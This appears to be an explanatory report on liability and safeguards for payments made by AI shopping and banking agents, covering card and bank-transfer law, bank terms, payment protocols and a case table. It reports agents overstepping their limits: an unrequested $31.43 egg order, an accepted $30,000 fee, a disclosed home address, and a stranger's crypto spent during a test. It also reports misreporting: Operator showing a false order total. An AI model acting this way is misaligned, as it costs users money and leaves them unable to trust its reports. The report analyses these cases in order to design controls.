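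To dispute an authorised charge for goods they did not accept, a cardholder must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. They can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. A customer who refuses delivery of the eggs therefore has a better case than one who eats them, and eating them would also count as a benefit under the definition of unauthorised use. Regulation Z also lets cardholders withhold payment over a dispute with a seller, but generally only for purchases of more than $50.

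### The same charge on a debit card

With a debit card, the bank could not rely on apparent authority. It would have to argue that Fowler had given Operator an access device. It is not obvious that he did, because he logged Operator in to a shop rather than a bank, and the shop already had the card number.

If the shop login counts as a means of access to his bank account, the exclusion applies and he pays the $31.43. If it doesn't, the transfer was arguably unauthorised because Operator had no actual authority to make it, and the bank would have to refund him. The debit card customer might then have a stronger legal argument than the credit card customer. This is only one reading of the definitions, and a bank would surely contest it.

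The debit card customer is still worse off at first, because the money has already left the account. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, and if it needs longer, it must provisionally return the money.

The customer's argument is much weaker if the agent has the password to the bank account itself. A bank password is clearly an access device, so Regulation E treats the agent's transfers as authorised until the customer notifies the bank, unless a court accepts that software falls outside the rule.

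### Whether the order is a contract

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under this law, an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, can form a contract even if nobody knew what it did or read the terms. So the fact that no human had clicked the button didn't by itself entitle Fowler to cancel the egg order.

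But a program's actions do not always legally bind its user. The federal E-SIGN Act, which has a similar rule, requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person being bound. This again raises the question of authority, so it is unclear whether the man whose agent accepted the $30,000 Davos speaking fee was bound by it.

The Uniform Act lets people undo some mistakes. For example, someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website can cancel the order if the site gave them no chance to correct the number, provided they notify the seller promptly and do not benefit from the goods. This rule does not fit the egg order well, because Fowler's own agent made the mistake and could have stopped at the checkout.

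In their official comments, the law's drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They also thought artificial intelligence might one day produce agents that act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

### European rules

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. If the customer denies consenting, the bank has the burden of proof, and a record that someone used the card or password is not necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the customer may have to bear up to €50 if a card was lost or stolen. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are similar, with a limit of £35.

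These rules have no direct equivalent of Regulation E's exclusion for people who were given access by the customer, so European customers may find it easier to argue that they never agreed to a particular payment. But customers must also protect their passwords, and they bear the whole loss if they fail to do so through gross negligence. A bank could argue that giving an agent a banking password was grossly negligent. It could also argue that the customer consented to the payment, because using the password was the agreed way of giving consent.

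Shoppers in the EU and UK can legally cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they can often avoid the question of who pays. This right would cover an unwanted printer but not the eggs, because it excludes goods that spoil quickly.

### What the banks put in their terms

Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online agreement in November. The bank advises customers not to use these agents and warns that, if they do, it will consider "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". This applies even when the agent misunderstands its instructions or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi also says it has no duty to investigate when an agent's actions conflict with the customer's prompts. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* said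 the update was meant to make the risks clearer.

Wells Fargo had a similar rule for human helpers before it mentioned AI agents. Under its May 2026 agreement, transactions by a customer's representatives counted as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". It defined a representative as a person, so it was unclear whether the rule covered software. According to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), from 24 November, requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

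The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes the full terms as stricter than this summary. Customers use agents "at your own risk", and the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised. Realtid reports that customers must also withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof of this, and show it to the bank on request. A Wells Fargo spokesperson defended the rule by saying that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's access outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it.

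Other banks have adopted similar or stricter policies. Webnews' *Le banche ora lanciano l'allarme per l'utilizzo dell'AI sui conti correnti* reports that PNC will not let customers authorise outside agents to start payments unless the bank expressly agrees. Shops are changing their terms too. Target now classifies agents' purchases as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

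| Bank | Date | Position on outside agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | November 2026 | Advises against them; treats their actions as authorised | Citi |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November 2026 | Allows them at the customer's risk; requires proof of withdrawn access | The National Law Review; Realtid |
| JPMorgan Chase | Terms changed 27 October 2026 (Realtid) or effective 1 January 2027 (The National Law Review) | Bars logins with the customer's password; a customer who allows one takes the risk | Realtid; The National Law Review |
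| Bank of America | 27 October 2026 | Holds customers who share logins responsible for what follows | Realtid; Webnews |
| PNC | 19 December 2026 | Bars payments started by agents without the bank's express consent | Webnews |
| Ally | November 2026 | Warns of large losses; holds customers responsible for agents' errors | Black Enterprise; Webnews |

These terms may not cover a case like the egg order. Citi's new section applies to agents that use its website or app, but Operator used a card saved with a shop. A separate cardholder agreement governs the card. The National Law Review recommends that banks consider adding provisions on agents to their debit and credit card agreements as well.

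A bank's terms also cannot take away consumers' rights under federal law, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act prohibits agreements that waive them. Realtid notes that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan limit their disclaimers to what the law allows. If a customer gave an agent a password and the agent exceeded its instructions, the terms do little more than restate Regulation E.

Two of the terms seem to go further than Regulation E. If an agent leaks a customer's password, Citi will treat anything a thief does with it as authorised. But the customer never gave the thief the password, so a transfer the thief made would probably still be unauthorised under the regulation. Wells Fargo's demand for proof is also doubtful, since the regulation requires customers only to notify the bank that a person's access has ended, not to prove it. A customer who had notified the bank could reasonably object if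 it refused a refund for lack of a screenshot.

It is less clear what happens if the agent ignores an order to stop. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, raised this problem in an American Banker article that Realtid cites. Under Regulation E, a customer who promptly notifies the bank should be protected from later transfers, whatever the agent does. This protection works only if the bank can shut the agent out, so The National Law Review advises banks to be ready to change passwords and reset registered devices on request.

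### What the banks had seen

On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that major US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Axios reporter Madison Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. Axios also found evidence of actions that customers appeared not to have authorised. In one example, an agent called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder.

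Mills added that the agents were not emptying accounts and were mostly following their users' instructions. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* notes that the Axios report, which relied on people familiar with the matter, does not establish any financial losses. Morgan Stanley told Axios it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Charles Schwab was blocking only 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money, according to The National Law Review.

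The banks therefore changed their terms to address a risk, without a documented series of losses. This can still be reasonable, since banks usually prefer to settle liability before they face thousands of claims. They also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The National Law Review cites a warning by the economist Torsten Slok that agents could move customers' savings from accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds.

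### Is shared access the same as consent?

Banks argue that the customer chose to share the password and that the bank had no way to know what the agent was supposed to do. An agent that logs in as the customer has the same permissions and leaves no separate record, so the bank can't distinguish a mistaken transfer from one the customer wanted. If banks had to refund every payment that a customer later blamed on an agent, some customers would make false claims, and other customers would eventually pay for them.

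Aaron Painter of Nametag makes a similar comparison in Kiplinger. If you give someone your card and they buy the wrong thing, he says, the bank considers the purchase authorised. He calls the result a "refund trap". His company sells identity checks, so he has an interest in stressing the danger, but the official commentary on the federal rules supports his description.

Customers can argue that letting an agent into an account is different from approving every action it takes there, a distinction made in IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, made a similar point to Wired, saying that consumers approve goals rather than individual clicks, as Realtid reports. A cousin who overspends knows what he was told and can be asked to pay the money back, whereas an agent may misread an ordinary request and has no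 money of its own. Many customers also have to share a login to use the product as its developer intended.

This is a good argument for changing the rules, but it is weaker as an interpretation of the current ones. Under Regulation E, a customer who gives a helper access bears the loss even if the helper lacked permission for a particular transfer. The customer's argument is stronger in cases like Fowler's, where the agent was allowed only to look, not to buy, and had a shop login rather than a bank password.

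Banks block agents as "unauthorised" because the bank has not approved them, but when a customer wants a refund, they call the same agents' payments "authorised" because the customer let the agent in. These positions are compatible, but customers can easily misunderstand them. A banking industry source told Reuters that an agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer shared the login voluntarily, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, similarly defended agents such as Muse by arguing that users had authorised them and that they were "in no way cyberattacks". That argument helps the agents' developers, but it also helps a bank that wants to refuse a refund.

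On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for shopping by AI agents. In their report, quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks warned of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and of disputes procedures that leave out some of the companies involved. They also said consumers do not know whether they will be protected or whom to contact if something goes wrong. The banks planned to discuss proposals with policymakers, including a requirement to disclose when an agent is involved in a purchase, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*.

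About a month later, Bank of America told customers that they would be responsible if they shared their logins with an agent. The bank was still developing procedures to decide who would be liable for payments an agent authorises, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The National Law Review reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

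Until that happens, the outcome of a dispute may depend on the customer's records. ConsumerAffairs recommends keeping the instructions, spending limits and approvals given to the agent, and describing accurately what the customer authorised and what the agent did. The disadvantage of an accurate description is that the bank learns the customer shared access. But reporting the charge as theft by a stranger would be false, and the bank's login records might contradict it.

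### American Express's exception

By April 2026, American Express had promised to "protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error", CBS News reported. Kiplinger describes it as the only credit card provider with such protection.

The protection covers only eligible cardholders who buy through specified agents, and American Express checks the agent's identity at the time of purchase. Operator bought the eggs through an ordinary checkout with a saved card, so the card company would have had no sign that an agent was involved. A similar purchase today would probably not be covered, even with an American Express card.

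Much will also depend on what the company accepts as an error. An agent that spends $140 on a printer after its user set an $80 limit has clearly made one. If it buys a $75 printer that doesn't work with the user's computer, the company could blame the agent's poor research or the user's vague request. The company's position still differs from the banks' terms, under which the customer would bear the loss in both cases.

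### Sellers and developers

When a bank refunds a disputed card payment, it can often recover the money from the seller through a chargeback. According to Mondaq, the seller's bank, and ultimately the seller, takes the loss unless it can show enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment. This gives shops a reason to distrust agents. If Instacart had to refund Fowler for the eggs it had already delivered, it would lose the $31.43 and still have to pay for the food and delivery, even though its checkout had worked normally.

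Instacart would have fairly good evidence, because the order came from Fowler's own account and used his saved card. But the more an agent looks like its user, the harder it is for a shop to prove later that the user wanted the purchase. Mondaq expects sellers to respond with their existing fraud controls, which may block legitimate agents along with criminals. Target's terms make the customer responsible for the purchase. Amazon has blocked Muse and sent legal demands to Perplexity over its Comet browser agent, according to The National Law Review, although liability may not be Amazon's only reason.

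The developer has more control over an agent's errors than the bank or the shop, but may owe the customer little. When Operator launched, OpenAI's US terms of use offered its services "as is" and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the customer had paid in the previous year. An Operator customer had paid at least $200, so this limit would not have ruled out a claim for $31.43, but the customer would still have had to show that OpenAI owed them something despite the disclaimer. Fowler had unusually good evidence for such a claim, since OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask before placing an order and later admitted that Operator had failed to do so.

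Few people would pursue such a small claim. The eggs cost $31.43, and filing a small claims case in California costs $30, although a winning claimant can usually get the fee back. A developer may also pay voluntarily. Anthropic refunded Jason Weitzman's gift card charges after some publicity.

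## Which limits would have prevented which losses?

A $20 cap on Geoffrey Fowler's card would have blocked the egg order, and a limit on each transfer would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's gift. Neither would have stopped the $30,000 promise in Davos or the sale of metal cubes below cost, because both limits apply only to payments and the agents made those mistakes without paying anyone.

### Where a limit can act

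Limits inside the model cover the most kinds of action, because an agent can ask its principal before it makes a promise, lowers a price or pays. They are also the least reliable, because a model can fail to ask, as OpenAI found in its own tests.

Limits in the payment system include caps, prepaid cards, single-use card numbers and lists of approved sellers. They still work when the model misreads the page. Operator reported a total of $19.68 for an order that cost $31.43, so an instruction to stay under $20 might not have prevented the purchase. A card with a $20 cap would have declined the $31.43 charge.

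Procedures put a person or a fixed check between the agent and the money. In the later version of Anthropic's shop, a person checked purchases, and the inventory system showed the agent what each item had cost.

Alerts and refunds come too late to prevent the first loss, but a quick alert can prevent a second. Fowler's card company alerted him within minutes, whereas OpenAI took 13 weeks to discover that its model had spent a stranger's test cryptocurrency.

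### A signed purchase in Google's AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The protocol uses digitally signed records, called mandates, to establish what a shopper approved. A mandate contains only terms that software can check, such as an item number or a price, so it may leave out much of what the shopper wanted.

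Each purchase needs two of these records. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom, and the companies that handle the payment check it. Each mandate can be "open", setting conditions for a future order, or "closed", approving one exact order.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* use the same sample purchase, a pair of gold trainers for $199. If the shopper wants the agent to buy them while she is away, the purchase follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

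1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One allows a single pair of these trainers from one named shop, and the other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
2. The shopper reads the drafts on a trusted screen and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The screen's software then signs them. This software must be ordinary, predictable code, not a language model.
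3. The shopper leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a statement of the order: one pair, $199, standard shipping, 30-day returns.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash of the shop's statement, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The company that holds her card details checks that $199 is within the $200 limit and that the shop is on the list. It then issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number.
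6. The shop checks the item and quantity against the mandates and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order, and the agent receives signed receipts.

If the shop had added $5 for delivery, the total would have been $204 and the check in step 5 would have failed. The shop or the card company can then ask the shopper to come back and approve the new total. A shop can also require the shopper to come back and approve a purchase when the request is vague, such as one that doesn't name a specific product.

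Under these rules, Operator could not have bought the eggs, because Fowler had asked only for a price and had signed nothing. But the rules apply only where companies have adopted them. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) makes signed mandates compulsory only after the shop and the agent's platform have both activated the feature. An agent that uses a saved card at an ordinary checkout can still buy without a signed mandate.

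The signature may also be weaker evidence of the shopper's approval than it seems. In the sample purchase, the key that signs the open mandates belongs to the agent's provider, so the shop has to trust that company to have obtained the approval.

AP2 separates the limit on one payment from the budget for a series. The newsroom shopkeeper's $80 limit applied only to single orders. If the shopkeeper had also had a $200 budget, the third $80 order would have failed. But some company has to keep a running total to enforce a budget. AP2 also forbids an agent to use one approval for several orders, but the agent's own software has to follow this rule, and that software may be what has gone wrong.

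A limit can also be written in the wrong unit. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its short example of an amount limit gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program wrote 20,000 to mean $200 and another read it as dollars, the limit would rise to $20,000.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets developers decide how an agent works out what its user wants. Before the agent buys anything in the user's absence, it must repeat the task back so the user can correct it. But if a user asks for a printer that works with her computer and the agent proposes one that doesn't, she may still sign, and every later check would then succeed.

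### How approval passes through the Agentic Commerce Protocol

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a different open standard, which the payment company created with OpenAI and Meta. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, the process starts once a user has chosen something to buy in ChatGPT.

If the user selects the same $199 trainers, OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment company with an allowance. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the allowance sets a maximum amount and an expiry time, and limits the payment to one shop and one checkout session. The payment company returns a token, which OpenAI forwards to the shop, and the shop charges $199. The shop can't use the token to charge $250 or to charge the card again next month, and a thief couldn't spend it elsewhere. The shop remains responsible for refunds.

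The sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* contains all these limits, plus at least one fraud signal, such as a check for people testing stolen card numbers. It doesn't contain a signature from the shopper, so the payment company has to trust that OpenAI obtained the shopper's approval.

In AP2, the shopper can set a $200 cap in advance and let the agent find an order that fits. In OpenAI's process, the cap comes from an order the shopper has already selected, so it mainly protects against overcharging and theft. This cap would stop an agent from adding a $3 priority fee after approval, but not from including the fee in the total it asks the shopper to approve.

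Few people used Instant Checkout, the feature OpenAI launched in September 2025 for buying inside ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI stopped prioritising it as a separate product and left checkout to the shops. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that Etsy saw few sales, and that Walmart shoppers were a third as likely to buy inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's site. A Walmart executive blamed the separate checkout for each item, which made customers fear receiving five boxes instead of one. OpenAI kept the protocol for sending shops' catalogues to ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026).

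### What was in use by late 2026

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works with dots, OpenAI's new line of agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that both requires a security check for every purchase and hides the user's card details from the agent.

Before each ChatGPT Wallet purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains. The approval also leaves a record of what the user authorised. This confirmation step is stronger than Operator's because the agent has no card number until the user approves.

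ChatGPT Wallet does not yet let users set limits in advance, although Visa has promised them for agents' purchases. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects users will eventually pre-approve purchases by amount, category or period. The wallet is the first product to use Agentic Commerce Experiences, American Express's scheme for agent purchases.

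At launch, the payment feature was open only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US who were 18 or over and had an eligible US card. Shops may also refuse the payments, and fraud systems can flag a legitimate agent as a criminal's bot. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) notes that Delta, United Airlines and Amazon ban agents from making purchases.

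Adding a safer payment method does not remove the existing ones. If Fowler had used such a wallet but left his card saved with Instacart, an agent logged in to his account might still have been able to charge the eggs to that card. Store credit raises the same problem, as it did for the customer who received an unwanted bikini.

### The limits tested against the cases

"Yes" in this table means that the limit would have prevented the loss if it had been in place and had worked.

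| Case | Asking first | Payment limit | Procedure | After the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's eggs, $31.43 | Yes: Fowler wanted only a price | Yes: the total was above a $20 cap | Yes: with no saved card, Fowler would have had to pay himself | No: the alert came after the order |
| Anthropic's cubes, sold below cost | Only if staff had to approve prices | No: a sale brings money in | Yes: the checkout could refuse prices below cost | No: customers had paid the agreed price |
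| Newsroom giveaway | No: the person approving wanted to see what would happen | Partly: it could block the PlayStation but not free snacks | Yes: staff could have kept control of prices | Partly: the newspaper returned the PlayStation |
| Lobstar Wilde's gift | Probably: Pash would have seen 52 million tokens | Yes: the gift was far above a $500 transfer limit | Yes: a balance check before buying would have revealed the older tokens | No: the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes |
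| AIXBT theft, about $100,000 | Only if approval took place outside the stolen control panel | Partly: it could reduce the sum if the intruder could not raise it | Probably: tighter access to the panel | Unlikely: blockchain transfers are normally final |
| Alpha Arena, $17,702 | Doubtful: a person might have approved the same trades | Partly: less leverage would have meant smaller losses | Partly: Nof1 could have stopped tying position size to the models' confidence | No: a losing trade gives no right to a refund |
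| Davos fee, about $30,000 | Yes: Heyneman could not afford it | No: the agent made a promise, not a payment | Yes: a person could have sent the acceptance | Unclear: it depends on whether he could withdraw |
| Muse's keyboard deal | Yes: Robb expected to approve offers | No: Robb was selling, not buying | Yes: Robb could have kept his address out of the reply template | No: the buyer already had the address |
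| Cass's model fees, about $100 | Only if it asked before trying again | Yes: a low prepaid balance with the model provider | Yes: a rule to stop after a few failed attempts | No: the provider had already run the model |
| Stranger's test ether | Yes: OpenAI could have refused | No: OpenAI could not cap a stranger's wallet | Yes: no internet access during the task | No: nobody has identified the owner |

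A cap has to be low enough and apply to the total cost of the order. The eggs themselves cost $13.19, so a $20 limit on the price of goods would have let the order through, as would a $40 cap on the total.

Lobstar Wilde's gift was worth 500 to 900 times a $500 limit, depending on the valuation. A limit set in tokens would not have required a reliable price. But the agent held the wallet's key, so Pash would have needed a wallet that enforced the limit itself, as the DX Terminal Pro platform did for trades, or one that required a second key for large transfers.

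A low card limit might have blocked a later payment to the Davos organisers, but Heyneman could still have owed the fee. He needed a confirmation step for messages, which is harder to build because the software has to detect when a message accepts a price. The below-cost sales of cubes would have been easier to prevent. If an item's $60 cost is on record, checkout software can reject a $37.50 price without having to interpret anyone's intentions.

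None of these limits would have protected the people who bought the memecoin that Truth Terminal promoted. They chose to spend their own money, and the bot had no access to it.

### Purchases that pass every check

An agent can respect its cap, use an approved seller and obtain a valid approval, and still buy the wrong thing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents choose in a simulated market developed mainly at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as particular dishes from a Mexican restaurant, and one or two features, such as parking. The customers' agents searched, asked questions, received offers and paid.

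The researchers scored each purchase with a formula:

utility = value × fit − price

A purchase's score is its value times its fit, minus its price. Value is twice the average price of the items, and fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If a meal costs $12 on average, its value is $24, so a suitable $10 meal scores $14. A $9 meal at a restaurant without the required parking scores −$9. A $12 spending cap would allow both meals, and an approval screen showing the items, total and card would not reveal the missing parking.

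When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Results were worse with an ordinary search, but the proprietary models still did better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

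These percentages may not apply to current agents, because the models date from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and the customers and businesses were invented. But the study shows agents failing to ask for better offers. A spending cap or signature cannot fix this, because the person approving a purchase sees only the offer the agent chose.

Most shopping tasks have no single correct answer to score an agent against. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes ACES, a mock online shop built for such tasks. An agent that can read images browses the shop, which the researchers change at random to measure how each change affects the agent's choices. For example, if an agent bought a kettle less often after the researchers moved it down the page and changed nothing else, the position must have mattered. The paper reports that different models choose differently, so a user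 whose agent switches to a new model could receive a different product under the same instructions and spending cap.

### How often an agent should ask

If an agent asks people to confirm every item, price and seller, they might as well do the shopping themselves. The usual solution is to require approval only for purchases above a threshold, but whether this is safer depends on how carefully people read the requests.

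Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a month, 34 for $25 and six for $300, and one in ten is a mistake that wastes the whole price. Without any checks, the expected loss is:

3.4 × $25 + 0.6 × $300 = $265

If the agent asks about all 40 purchases and the user reads half of the requests properly, she misses half of the mistakes and loses about $133. If it asks only about the six large purchases and she reads every request, she loses $85, all of it on small items. Asking about everything loses her less only if she reads more than about 68% of the requests properly (1 − 85 ÷ 265).

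There is little direct evidence on how closely people read an agent's payment requests. Meta's executives worried that constant requests would make people approve them by reflex, but they had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. Robb's choice of "Allow Always" shows that a person can misunderstand even a single request, but one case can't show how common this is.

An agent with only a per-purchase threshold could make hundreds of small purchases without asking for approval, so it also needs a limit on total spending. AP2 can express both, for example $25 per payment and $300 overall.

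Some actions should require approval regardless of the amount. Muse agreed to a price of only $10, but it also gave a stranger Robb's home address. A sensible rule would require the agent to ask before it accepts an offer, discloses an address, deals with a new seller or makes an irreversible transfer. It could still reorder routine supplies, such as printer paper, without asking.
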